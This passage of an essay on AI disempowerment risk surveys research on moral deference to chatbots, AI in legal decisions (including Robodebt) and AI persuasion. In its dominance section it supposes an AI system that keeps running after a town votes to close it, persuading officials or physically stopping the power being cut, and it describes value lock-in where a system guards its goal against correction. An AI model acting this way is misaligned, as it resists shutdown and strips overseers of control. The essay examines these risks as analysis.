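The second study, with 274 Americans, included a group that didn't talk to a chatbot, and the effects were of a similar size. Participants also gave their views on 11 policies the chatbots hadn't discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns. The deontological chatbot shifted people towards rules, and this shift was associated with lower support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The policies don't all belong to one political side, so the chatbot seems to have made people warier of change in general. The utilitarian chatbot had no consistent effect of this kind, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what they will be.

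Both chatbots were much more one-sided than an ordinary assistant, so these figures can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's effect on its users. But they do pose a difficulty for extrapolated volition, because two groups of similar people spent a session reflecting on the same dilemmas with a patient, well-informed partner, and their views were further apart afterward. Years of careful thought might cancel out such influences or add to them.

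People seem more cautious about letting AI act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values and built three AI advisors around each person's answers. The advisors responded to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for work. One recommended the option the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option.

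When deciding whom to ask, participants chose the third advisor 40% of the time and the one that matched them in everything 31% of the time. They may have wanted a challenge from someone who shared their priorities. Or the researchers, who used a questionnaire to infer which option participants preferred instead of asking them directly, may have inferred wrongly. When Park and colleagues moved on to new tasks, participants refused all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message, and 38% of choices about who should act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but the results suggest that many people who are happy to take advice from AI don't want to hand over the decision.

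### AI as moral arbiter in real conversations

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for several kinds of "disempowerment potential", including the potential to distort value judgements, which arises when users hand moral questions over to the AI. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically relies on the AI for moral judgement and might say that they trust only its ethical guidance.

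Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones in about 1 in 210 and mild ones in about 1 in 70. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases daily at that rate.

In many of these conversations, Claude judged people it knew only from the user's description. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users to leave them, and in some disputes assigned blame in percentages. Users almost always asked for these judgements and rarely argued with them. Some ended relationships based on Claude's answers. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment.

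In the main sample, however, Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user whose value judgements had actually become distorted. They warn that this proves little, because they could count a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. Someone who realises a year later that she was wrong to leave her partner is unlikely to return to the conversation and say so. Users did express regret about some messages that Claude had drafted for them, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

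The ratings are less certain because Claude Opus 4.5 made them. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's, but that isn't a demanding standard on a four-level scale.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the advice or taken on a judgement that wasn't really theirs. This is a problem for developers who use such ratings in training, because users usually rate advice before finding out how it worked out. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

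The share of such conversations in the rated sample also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why. People may have become more comfortable asking for this kind of advice, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

### How deference could become catastrophic

Harms such as a few thousand bad break-ups are sad, but they are not close to a catastrophe, and humanity recovers from them. Deference could threaten humanity's prospects only if it were much more widespread and something stopped people from noticing or correcting the resulting mistakes.

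One danger is that everybody makes the same mistake. Imagine 1,000 human advisers who each get 10% of moral questions wrong, though mostly different questions, and an AI system that gets only 2% wrong. The system gives better advice, but if everyone uses it, they all get the same wrong answers to that 2%, and nobody has a neighbour with the right answer to make them think again. Most such errors would do limited damage, but a few might do more, for instance if the system wrongly concluded that every copy of a computer program has the same claim to land and energy as a person, and people followed its advice and gave up their share. Takemoto found that larger models vary less in how closely they match human preferences. This might be an early sign of uniformity, though models can be equally far from human preferences in different directions.

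Values could also become permanently fixed, which is called value lock-in. Bostrom explains how this might happen, although he presents it as good news. A system with a friendly goal would not choose to change that goal, because the change would make the goal less likely to be achieved, just as someone who cares about you doesn't want to become someone who would hurt you. He therefore recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal. But a system would protect a slightly mistaken goal in the same way, and this could produce the false utopia he warns about.

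Human rulers have tried to fix their subjects' values too, but rulers die and their heirs have different ideas. Software can be copied exactly and doesn't age, but even a stable system could lock in values only if it had the power to resist people who tried to overrule it, or if people no longer wanted to. Deference could remove that desire over a few generations, since people who learned their morals from a system would judge it by the standards it had taught them.

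The remaining danger is that people lose moral skill through disuse. Sharma and colleagues note that losing a skill is often harmless. For example, few people can still navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation has made that skill largely unnecessary. They think the loss disempowers people only if they need the skill to see the world accurately, to know what matters to them or to act on it. Moral judgement is clearly such a skill.

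Krook's central worry in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) is a handover of power to AI that sincerely acts in people's interests. In his scenario, the AI's decisions are so much better that it seems illogical for people to decide anything for themselves, and institutions come to resist human decisions. Krook considers this an existential risk even if everyone is comfortable, because he thinks nothing can make up for the loss of autonomy.

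Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court finds somebody incapable of running their own life and appoints a guardian to do it. In his scenario, AI would be the guardian of all of humanity. The singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money and daily schedule while she continued to tour the world.

The comparison shows that a person can be wronged by someone who manages their affairs well. It also explains why getting out is hard, since people under a guardian get little practice at the decisions they would have to make to prove themselves capable. But it makes the beginning of Krook's scenario look more sinister than it is, because a conservatorship begins with a court order, often against the person's wishes, while Krook's scenario begins with people choosing convenience. It also makes the end look less sinister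 than it is, because Spears could ask a judge to end her conservatorship, and there might be no judge to ask if the guardian ran every institution.

Krook's claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy is too strong. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and many people would give up driving for that. His assumptions are also in some tension, because if autonomy is worth more than any reward, keeping it and accepting worse results can't be illogical. Krook could answer that people will trade autonomy away in pieces, each too small to seem worth defending. That argument is plausible even if autonomy isn't priceless.

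The evidence that people would lose their skill at moral judgement is thin. Krook cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it, and he quotes students who say they can no longer spell without autocorrect. These are people's own reports about work and study, and they don't show that anyone's moral judgement has declined.

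### A hospital that ranks its patients

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. A 75-year-old woman has a 30% chance of surviving without the bed and an 80% chance with it. A 35-year-old man has a 60% chance without it and a 90% chance with it. The hospital's AI system ranks the patients and shows these figures along with the rule it applied.

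Who gets the bed depends on the hospital's rule, and no medical discovery could show which rule is right. If the bed goes to whoever gains most from it, the woman comes first, because her chance of survival rises by 50 percentage points and his by 30. If it goes to whoever is most likely to survive with it, the man comes first. He also comes first if the hospital counts the years of life gained. If she would live another 10 years and he another 45, the bed adds an average of 5 years to her life (50% of 10) and 13.5 to his (30% of 45).

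People still decide what the system should calculate, and because the doctors can see its reasons, they can contest them. One might point out that the woman improved overnight, so her 30% is out of date. Another might object to counting years of life, since that will nearly always put old people last, and ask the hospital's ethics committee to change the rule.

A few years later the hospital buys a better system, so complex that it gives only a ranking. In its first year, 20 more patients in every thousand survive. That is a strong argument for using it, and those patients' families would have good reason to be angry if the hospital went back to the old one.

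The doctors may still overrule the ranking, but they now have only a feeling to justify doing so. A doctor who overrules it will have to explain herself if the patient dies, and one who follows it won't, so the doctors gradually stop overruling it. If the new system counts years of life, nobody at the hospital knows, and they can't find out from the survival figures. Those figures might even improve because the system is turning away old people who would have been harder to save.

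By then the same system may be ranking patients in hundreds of other hospitals. Its developer may train the next version on past rankings, which would make a rule nobody chose the standard for a correct ranking. Young doctors will have qualified without having to decide who gets a bed.

Showing the reasons again would help only if the doctors used them. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, participants who could read ChatGPT's reasons followed its advice as much as those who couldn't. A hospital that wanted real checks would have to give its doctors time to disagree and protect them when they did. It could also ask them to rank some of the patients themselves before they saw the system's list. That would show where the two rankings differ and keep the doctors in practice, though it would take an hour or so that they could have spent treating people. The hospital could then switch the system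 off if it needed to, because its staff would still know how to decide who gets the bed.

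## Could AI take over legal decisions?

Legal decisions bind people who disagree with them, unlike the moral guidance people get from chatbots. If a tenant loses a court case, for example, bailiffs will enforce the judgment. An AI system can gain this kind of authority openly, when a law grants it, or quietly, when officials routinely approve whatever it produces.

### Four degrees of legal authority

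An AI system could have any of four degrees of authority over a dispute between a landlord and a tenant about an £800 deposit.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | Summarises the tenancy agreement and finds earlier cases | A judge reaches the decision |
| Recommendation | Proposes, with reasons, that the landlord return £500 | A judge accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
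| Decision with appeal | Orders the landlord to return £500 | A judge hears the case if either side appeals |
| Final decision | Orders the landlord to return £500 | Nobody can reopen the case, though parliament can change the law for later ones |

The biggest legal step is from letting AI recommend decisions to letting it make them, because a recommendation binds nobody, but the difference can be very small in practice. Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, warned in August 2026 that a judge who receives 1,000 recommended decisions will "inevitably" approve them under pressure of time and money, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026).

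An easy appeal may therefore protect people better than requiring a judge to sign every decision. A judge with 1,000 decisions to sign doesn't know which ones are wrong, and an appeal gives the judge a reason to examine one of them closely. But appeals help only people who can tell that something has gone wrong and have the time and money to challenge it.

### What courts use AI for now

Courts use AI mostly for research and drafting. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by law professor Eric Posner, mentions surveys in which a majority of US federal judges reported using AI tools in some capacity. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer didn't affect the outcome, and he disclosed that he had asked. Some judges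 and scholars hope that asking models such questions can provide objective evidence of what legal words mean to ordinary people. *Against AI Jurisprudence*, by Pruss and Allen, calls this a false promise.

British judges describe a similarly limited role for AI. Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system* reports that a tax judge used AI to summarise documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and checked them himself. The government wants AI to transcribe hearings, summarise judgments and help schedule cases, according to Legal Cheek's *Justice Sec Lammy unveils AI courts plan to tackle criminal case backlog* (2026). Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told the House of Lords that AI would be "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art" (quoted in Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions*, 2026).

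Even when AI does only routine work, it can change a decision by supplying false information to the people with the authority to decide. Lawyers have filed many documents citing cases that a chatbot invented, and some of those cases have ended up in rulings. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order because the trial judge had signed a draft, written by one side's lawyer, that relied on two cases that didn't exist. Two US federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings the same year and later told the Senate that their staff had used AI. Storey's *David Lammy considering bringing AI to the courts* reports that Microsoft's Copilot invented a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, which British police used to help justify banning Maccabi fans from a real match.

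Private arbitration has gone further. In December 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone, up to a certain value. It assesses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, according to Legal Futures' *Vos*. The AI's role here is to recommend. eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention, which is closer to decision with appeal. A buyer who loses can in principle still go to court, though few would do so over a small purchase.

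No country appears to have given an AI system the final decision in its courts. In 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement, but a minister isn't a judge, and the decree made Rama himself responsible for how Diella works. The same year, the United Arab Emirates set up an office to use AI in drafting and reviewing legislation. The AI is only helping to prepare laws as long as people decide whether to enact them.

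Some rules are meant to keep things this way. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that help judges to interpret facts and apply the law as "high risk", which means they are subject to duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Purely administrative tools, such as transcription, are not in this class. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* suggests that the classification might slow the spread of judicial AI in Europe, though it also says the era of judicial AI has arrived. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, and those for courts now start on December 2, 2027.

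### GPT-4o hears a war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The case is a simulated appeal based on a real war-crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions vary whether the defendant is sympathetic, which should make no legal difference, and whether the decision under appeal conflicts with an earlier ruling, which should matter legally.

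*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports on a study in which judges had 55 minutes to review a decision. The precedent had no detectable effect on them, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Their written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but didn't mention the defendant's character.

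GPT-4o did the opposite, following the precedent and ignoring the defendant's character. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two scholars edited, describes several attempts to make the model behave more like the judges. Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

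Whether this makes GPT-4o a better judge depends on whether sympathy is simply a bias or part of judging. Posner doubts that GPT-4o is better, because law students behave in the same way. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), 91 students at elite US law schools decided the same case and, like GPT-4o, responded to the law and not to the defendant. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in his lecture. Experienced judges may have learned when a strict reading of the rules leads to injustice. Lord Sumption, a former justice of the UK Supreme Court, similarly argues in Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* that judging needs empathy, and that a judge's moral and emotional response to a case is part of the job.

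The war-crimes case is a poor example of this kind of wisdom, though. The judges didn't mention the defendant's character in their reasons, which suggests they either didn't notice its influence or wouldn't have defended it in public.

Generalising from this experiment about people or machines is also risky. With 31 judges and four versions, each version had about eight judges. The precedent was deliberately weak, so a judge who set it aside wasn't necessarily ignoring the law. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected the outcome, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The experiment also tested only one model, now more than two years old, and running it many times is like asking a single judge repeatedly.

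Posner said in 2026 that the pattern had held in further experiments. In one, judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Where the law sets a flexible standard, however, a departure from it isn't always an error. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the war-crimes case with a leading 2026 model.

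### Consistent, but not always right

AI models agree with one another on legal questions far more than people do. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found this across different model families and prompt wordings. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models and people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' typical answers were mostly close to people's, but their answers varied much less. On a question about a landlord's notice, nearly every model answered 24. The models could also agree on something most people rejected. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons.

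*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with 123 retired judges on criminal sentencing. Every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper presents this as a sign of greater accuracy, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. This is a weak test because a program that always returned the average sentence would get a perfect score, and if judges as a group were too harsh on some kinds of defendant, the program would be too.

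Other tests suggest that an AI judgment can be well written but poorly reasoned. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They got 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. The examiners said that the best answers, notably those of GPT-4.1, could look professionally drafted to a non-expert, yet contained "cardinal errors". Newer models would probably do better. But *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found almost no correlation (0.08) between how thorough a model's reasoning was and whether it predicted the outcome correctly. A reviewer who picked out good decisions by how thorough their reasoning looked would do little better than chance.

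AI models also have biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that a person's prestige influenced the models somewhat less than it influences people, but the models were more inclined than people to rate someone favorably for being a victim.

To give a fair hearing, a judge must also be open to persuasion without always siding with the better speaker. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) presents a way to measure how easily AI models are swayed. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the judges had disagreed. Some AI models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and others decided the cases. If a model's verdict on the same facts changes with the skill of the advocate, the model is too easily swayed. A court that used such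 a model would favour whoever could afford the best advocate, though human courts have long had the same problem.

### Why courts might hand over decisions anyway

The case for AI in courts rests mainly on how badly the present system serves many people. David Lammy, the British justice secretary, said that the criminal courts were "on the point of collapse" when his party took office, with victims waiting years for justice. In civil cases, Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, says that people with small and moderate claims have very poor access to justice because of the cost of lawyers and the risk of having to pay the other side's. It wouldn't be sensible for a tenant to spend £2,000 to find out whether she would win back an £800 deposit, so she may never get a human judge, and a machine's decision is usually the only one she could get.

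Human judges are inconsistent too. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges had eaten. Critics point out that the cases weren't heard in random order, so hunger may not be the explanation. But the spread among the 123 retired judges is harder to dismiss, and a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is available.

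AI might reduce the courts' workload, but it also adds to it. It helps people without lawyers to write their claims, and Baroness Carr says that many judges find these claims shorter and easier to follow than unaided ones. This help is good for justice but leads to more claims. Lord Briggs expects a "tsunami" of them and thinks the civil courts will be overwhelmed unless they automate their response. Vos said it was "now inevitable", for economic reasons, that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions (quoted in Local Government Lawyer, *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*).

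Most of the judges who favour letting AI decide cases would limit it to small cases and willing parties. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested in November 2026 that AI might decide low-value civil disputes, particularly if both sides agreed. He also described a model in which AI would decide planning, welfare and regulatory cases first, and a human court could review the result (Hilborne, 2026). He thinks the European Convention on Human Rights might allow this, because the European Court of Human Rights already accepts decisions by specialist officials when courts properly supervise them. He said serious criminal cases would be "a very different matter".

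Vos saw the lack of consent as a legal obstacle as well. He asked whether a machine could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the Convention guarantees, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*. However, people can consent without having much choice. A tenant who needs her deposit for the next flat might accept a machine's decision in two minutes because a human hearing would take two years.

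### The human as rubber stamp

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, often because it is usually right. The Bulgarian article *AI искове, AI съдия* reports Lord Sales's view that the danger grows as the machine improves, and the "human in the loop" gradually becomes a rubber stamp.

Suppose an AI system gets one case in five wrong. A judge who reads 100 of its decisions will find about 20 errors and stay alert. If it gets only one in 500 wrong, she may check carefully for weeks, find nothing, and probably stop checking. That is reasonable for any single case, but a country that decides five million cases a year this way will have 10,000 wrong decisions, nearly all of them signed by a judge.

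AI can also influence a judge who doesn't accept its whole answer. In *Intelligence v Independence*, Rozenberg reports a warning that attractive AI-written text may subtly narrow the judge's own analysis. Nobody would find an error in the resulting judgment, because the judge would never have thought of a competing argument.

Lord Sales worries about a longer-term loss of skill in law, like the one Salatino and colleagues fear in science. Junior lawyers learn by reading 50 cases and gradually seeing which ones matter, and firms are handing that work to AI. He said that a system which requires human checks but abolishes the training people need to do them "is not a sustainable model". He suggested training some lawyers and judges without AI, so that a smaller and better-trained group could supervise it, though he accepted that this could be expensive.

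In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court, alleging that the judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling, without any human thought. Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from such lawsuits for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, but the litigant argued that a ruling made by a machine isn't a judicial act. In August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case because issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function.

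The decision shows that a judge who delegates everything to AI keeps her full legal protection against being sued. The court didn't find that the judge had used AI, though, and it didn't say that a judge may let AI decide or that such a ruling would be valid. As the law professor Eugene Volokh points out at Reason, a litigant can still raise the complaint on appeal in the state courts or in disciplinary proceedings. But the person who loses has to challenge the ruling itself, and may have no way of learning how the judge reached it.

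### Robodebt

The best-documented example of harm from automated legal authority involved a system with hardly any intelligence. From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared what people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records to find those who had been overpaid benefits.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

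Suppose a woman claims benefits while unemployed for the first half of the year, then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. She owes nothing. But the scheme averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 fortnights in which she had no income. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (a simplified rule), the scheme wrongly calculates that she was overpaid by A$400 in each of those fortnights and owes A$5,200.

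A person checking her file would have seen the problem and asked her employer for the payslips, which is roughly what officials used to do. Under Robodebt, the woman had to prove that she didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she didn't reply, the government relied on the average. It could then take the money from her benefits or tax refund, or send debt collectors.

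When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

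The commission also found that many people had known of the problem. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet said no change was necessary. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average was not proof of a debt. The department accepted those losses, didn't appeal to a court that could have settled the question for everyone, and kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so others with the same problem couldn't find them. The government conceded in November 2019, after Deanna Amato had challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

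A machine can therefore do legal harm on a large scale without being clever. Robodebt did it by dividing annual income by 26, because it had the authority to create debts and the people affected could hardly contest them. It worked exactly as officials had designed it, and some of them had reason to know that it was unlawful. A more capable system would probably have detected that annual income is a poor guide to what someone earned in a given fortnight. But if it had made a subtler mistake, its victims would have found that much harder to prove than a bad average.

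### From injustice to a danger for humanity

Robodebt ruined lives but did not threaten Australia's future or humanity's. It ended because Amato could go to court, the government conceded, and ministers could close the scheme. Automated law could become an existential danger only if appeal, human enforcement and legislation all stopped working in most of the world and stayed that way.

Appeals could become useless even in a country that keeps the right of appeal. Judges might lose the skill to find mistakes, or they might check one model's decision by using another. Since models tend to give similar answers, the second would often repeat the first one's error, and the matching answer would look like independent confirmation.

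Enforcement is a stronger safeguard for now, because bailiffs and police officers can refuse to carry out a judgment. Robodebt partly bypassed this safeguard, because a payment system can withhold money without sending anyone to collect it. But software can't evict a family or hold a prisoner by itself. If automated police could do those things, the problem would be more about power than law.

The power to legislate is the hardest to take from humans. A parliament would lose its ability to take back authority from AI only if its members could no longer understand the laws they pass, or if a constitutional court that depended on AI struck down the law that did so. A shortage of judges seems to me a more likely obstacle. If human judges once handled a million cases a year and AI now handles 20 million, returning those cases to humans would take 20 times as many judges as the country used to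 have. Parliament could still vote to do it, but the courts would immediately stop working.

Even if all this happened in one country, nearly 200 others have their own courts and could learn from the failure. On its own, automated law would not lead to extinction. At worst, it would permanently disempower people, and nothing courts are doing now comes close to that.

Handing legal decisions to AI matters more than handing over other kinds, because people usually use the law to take other decisions back. A statute can ban a machine, and a court can order a company to switch one off. A society that had let AI run its hospitals and factories could regain control of them this way, provided that people still controlled the courts. Lord Briggs says that what courts use AI for should be decided democratically, not by judges, and Vos thinks that only legislation should allow machines to replace judges.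 But busy judges could hand over decisions in practice without any legislation, by approving AI recommendations they haven't had time to read.

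## Could AI come to dominate society?

A court can order a company to switch off an AI system, but the order has no effect unless someone can and will carry it out. Social dominance is the power to decide outcomes over people's objections, and it could rest on persuasion, economic control, political control or force.

Suppose a town votes to close a data centre, but the AI system inside it keeps running. The system could achieve this through persuasion, but only indirectly, because the residents it convinces no longer object. To prevail over those who still object, it would have to convince enough other residents to reverse the vote, or persuade an official to delay the order.

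To gain economic control, an AI system, or the company that owns it, would have to control something that people need and can't quickly replace. It wouldn't have to change anyone's mind. If a data centre provides most of a town's tax revenue and its software runs the water supply, residents may still want it closed but be unable to do without the revenue and the software.

With political control, the system could get the vote cancelled, perhaps through a government with the legal power to overrule the town. This would work only while officials and police cooperated. With coercive control, the system or its allies could physically stop anyone who came to cut the power.

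Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people in tens of thousands of conversations, but the case that AI could dominate society through economic power or coercion rests almost entirely on argument and comparisons with history.

### AI models against champion debaters

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without knowing which, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

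The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Another group had qualified through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
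|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They gained about one point, which may have been due to chance. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI average.

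The AI models had an obvious advantage in length and speed, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they lost their lead over the coached debaters. The models also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more such claims shifted opinion further.

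So the models may have won mainly by fitting more facts into 14 minutes. This suggests that their advantage could shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words at a glance, though the experiments didn't test this. The number of facts can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed-down models still made more than twice as many checkable claims as the coached debaters and did no better.

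The fourth experiment measured behaviour. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with eighteen canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence.

This is the source of the claim that AI was nearly three times as effective as professionals, which compares the two increases, not the total sums given. A revised version of the paper reports increases of 21.3 pence for the AI and 6.6 pence for the canvassers, a ratio slightly above three. Both ratios are unreliable because the canvassers' effect was so uncertain (the 95% interval in the first version runs from 0 to 12.8 pence). The gap of 10.8 pence between the AI and the canvassers is more reliable, with an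 interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The shifts in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a person or an AI had caused them. The researchers gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on how much they donated.

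### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that persuasive AI won't be limited to whoever has the largest model. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points.

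The team also trained a model to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions based on psychological theories, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than that basic instruction.

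The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A participant who felt well informed after a conversation could have been persuaded partly by false claims.

### From one volunteer to a whole society

A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is the average change among people who agreed to take part in a conversation for pay, and it doesn't mean that 13% of people change sides.

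Suppose a campaign gets 2% of a country's voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, and each of them moves by 13 points. Averaged over all voters, opinion moves by 0.26 points. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month, and at that rate the national shift would fall to about 0.1 points in the same time. A rival campaign with its own chatbot could cancel even that. A shift that small might still matter in a very close election, but it wouldn't give anyone control of a country.

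Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and colleagues, and they can close the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is, and that people may trust someone they know more than a stranger or a machine. Labelling messages as written by AI looks like a weak defence so far, since it has not made them less persuasive.

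The calculation changes if people seek out the persuader themselves. Millions already ask AI assistants for advice, and in the experiments on moral views, the effects of one session lasted two weeks. A company with a very popular assistant could decide which positions the assistant argues for, which would give the company influence even if every campaign had equal access to the model. Rival assistants would limit that influence unless they all favored the same positions.

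It is also much easier to persuade one official than a nation. Chan and colleagues worry that someone with privileged or secret access to a leading system could use it to persuade key decision-makers. If the decision is secret, the official may hear few opposing views. Expertise offers only a little protection. In the debating experiments, AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew an issue fairly well and 7.0 among those who knew less. But an official can usually wait a week and consult someone else, and the follow-up results suggest waiting would help.

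### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain step by step how people might hand over power to AI. They start with two reasons why institutions serve people. The first is that people deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions can't function without people, so they must keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

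In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. If AI systems do the work instead, households have less to spend, and companies may earn more by serving other companies, governments or AI systems. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't.

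Workers may get little warning before wages collapse. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise in the early years of automation, and the collapse comes before machines have taken over every task.

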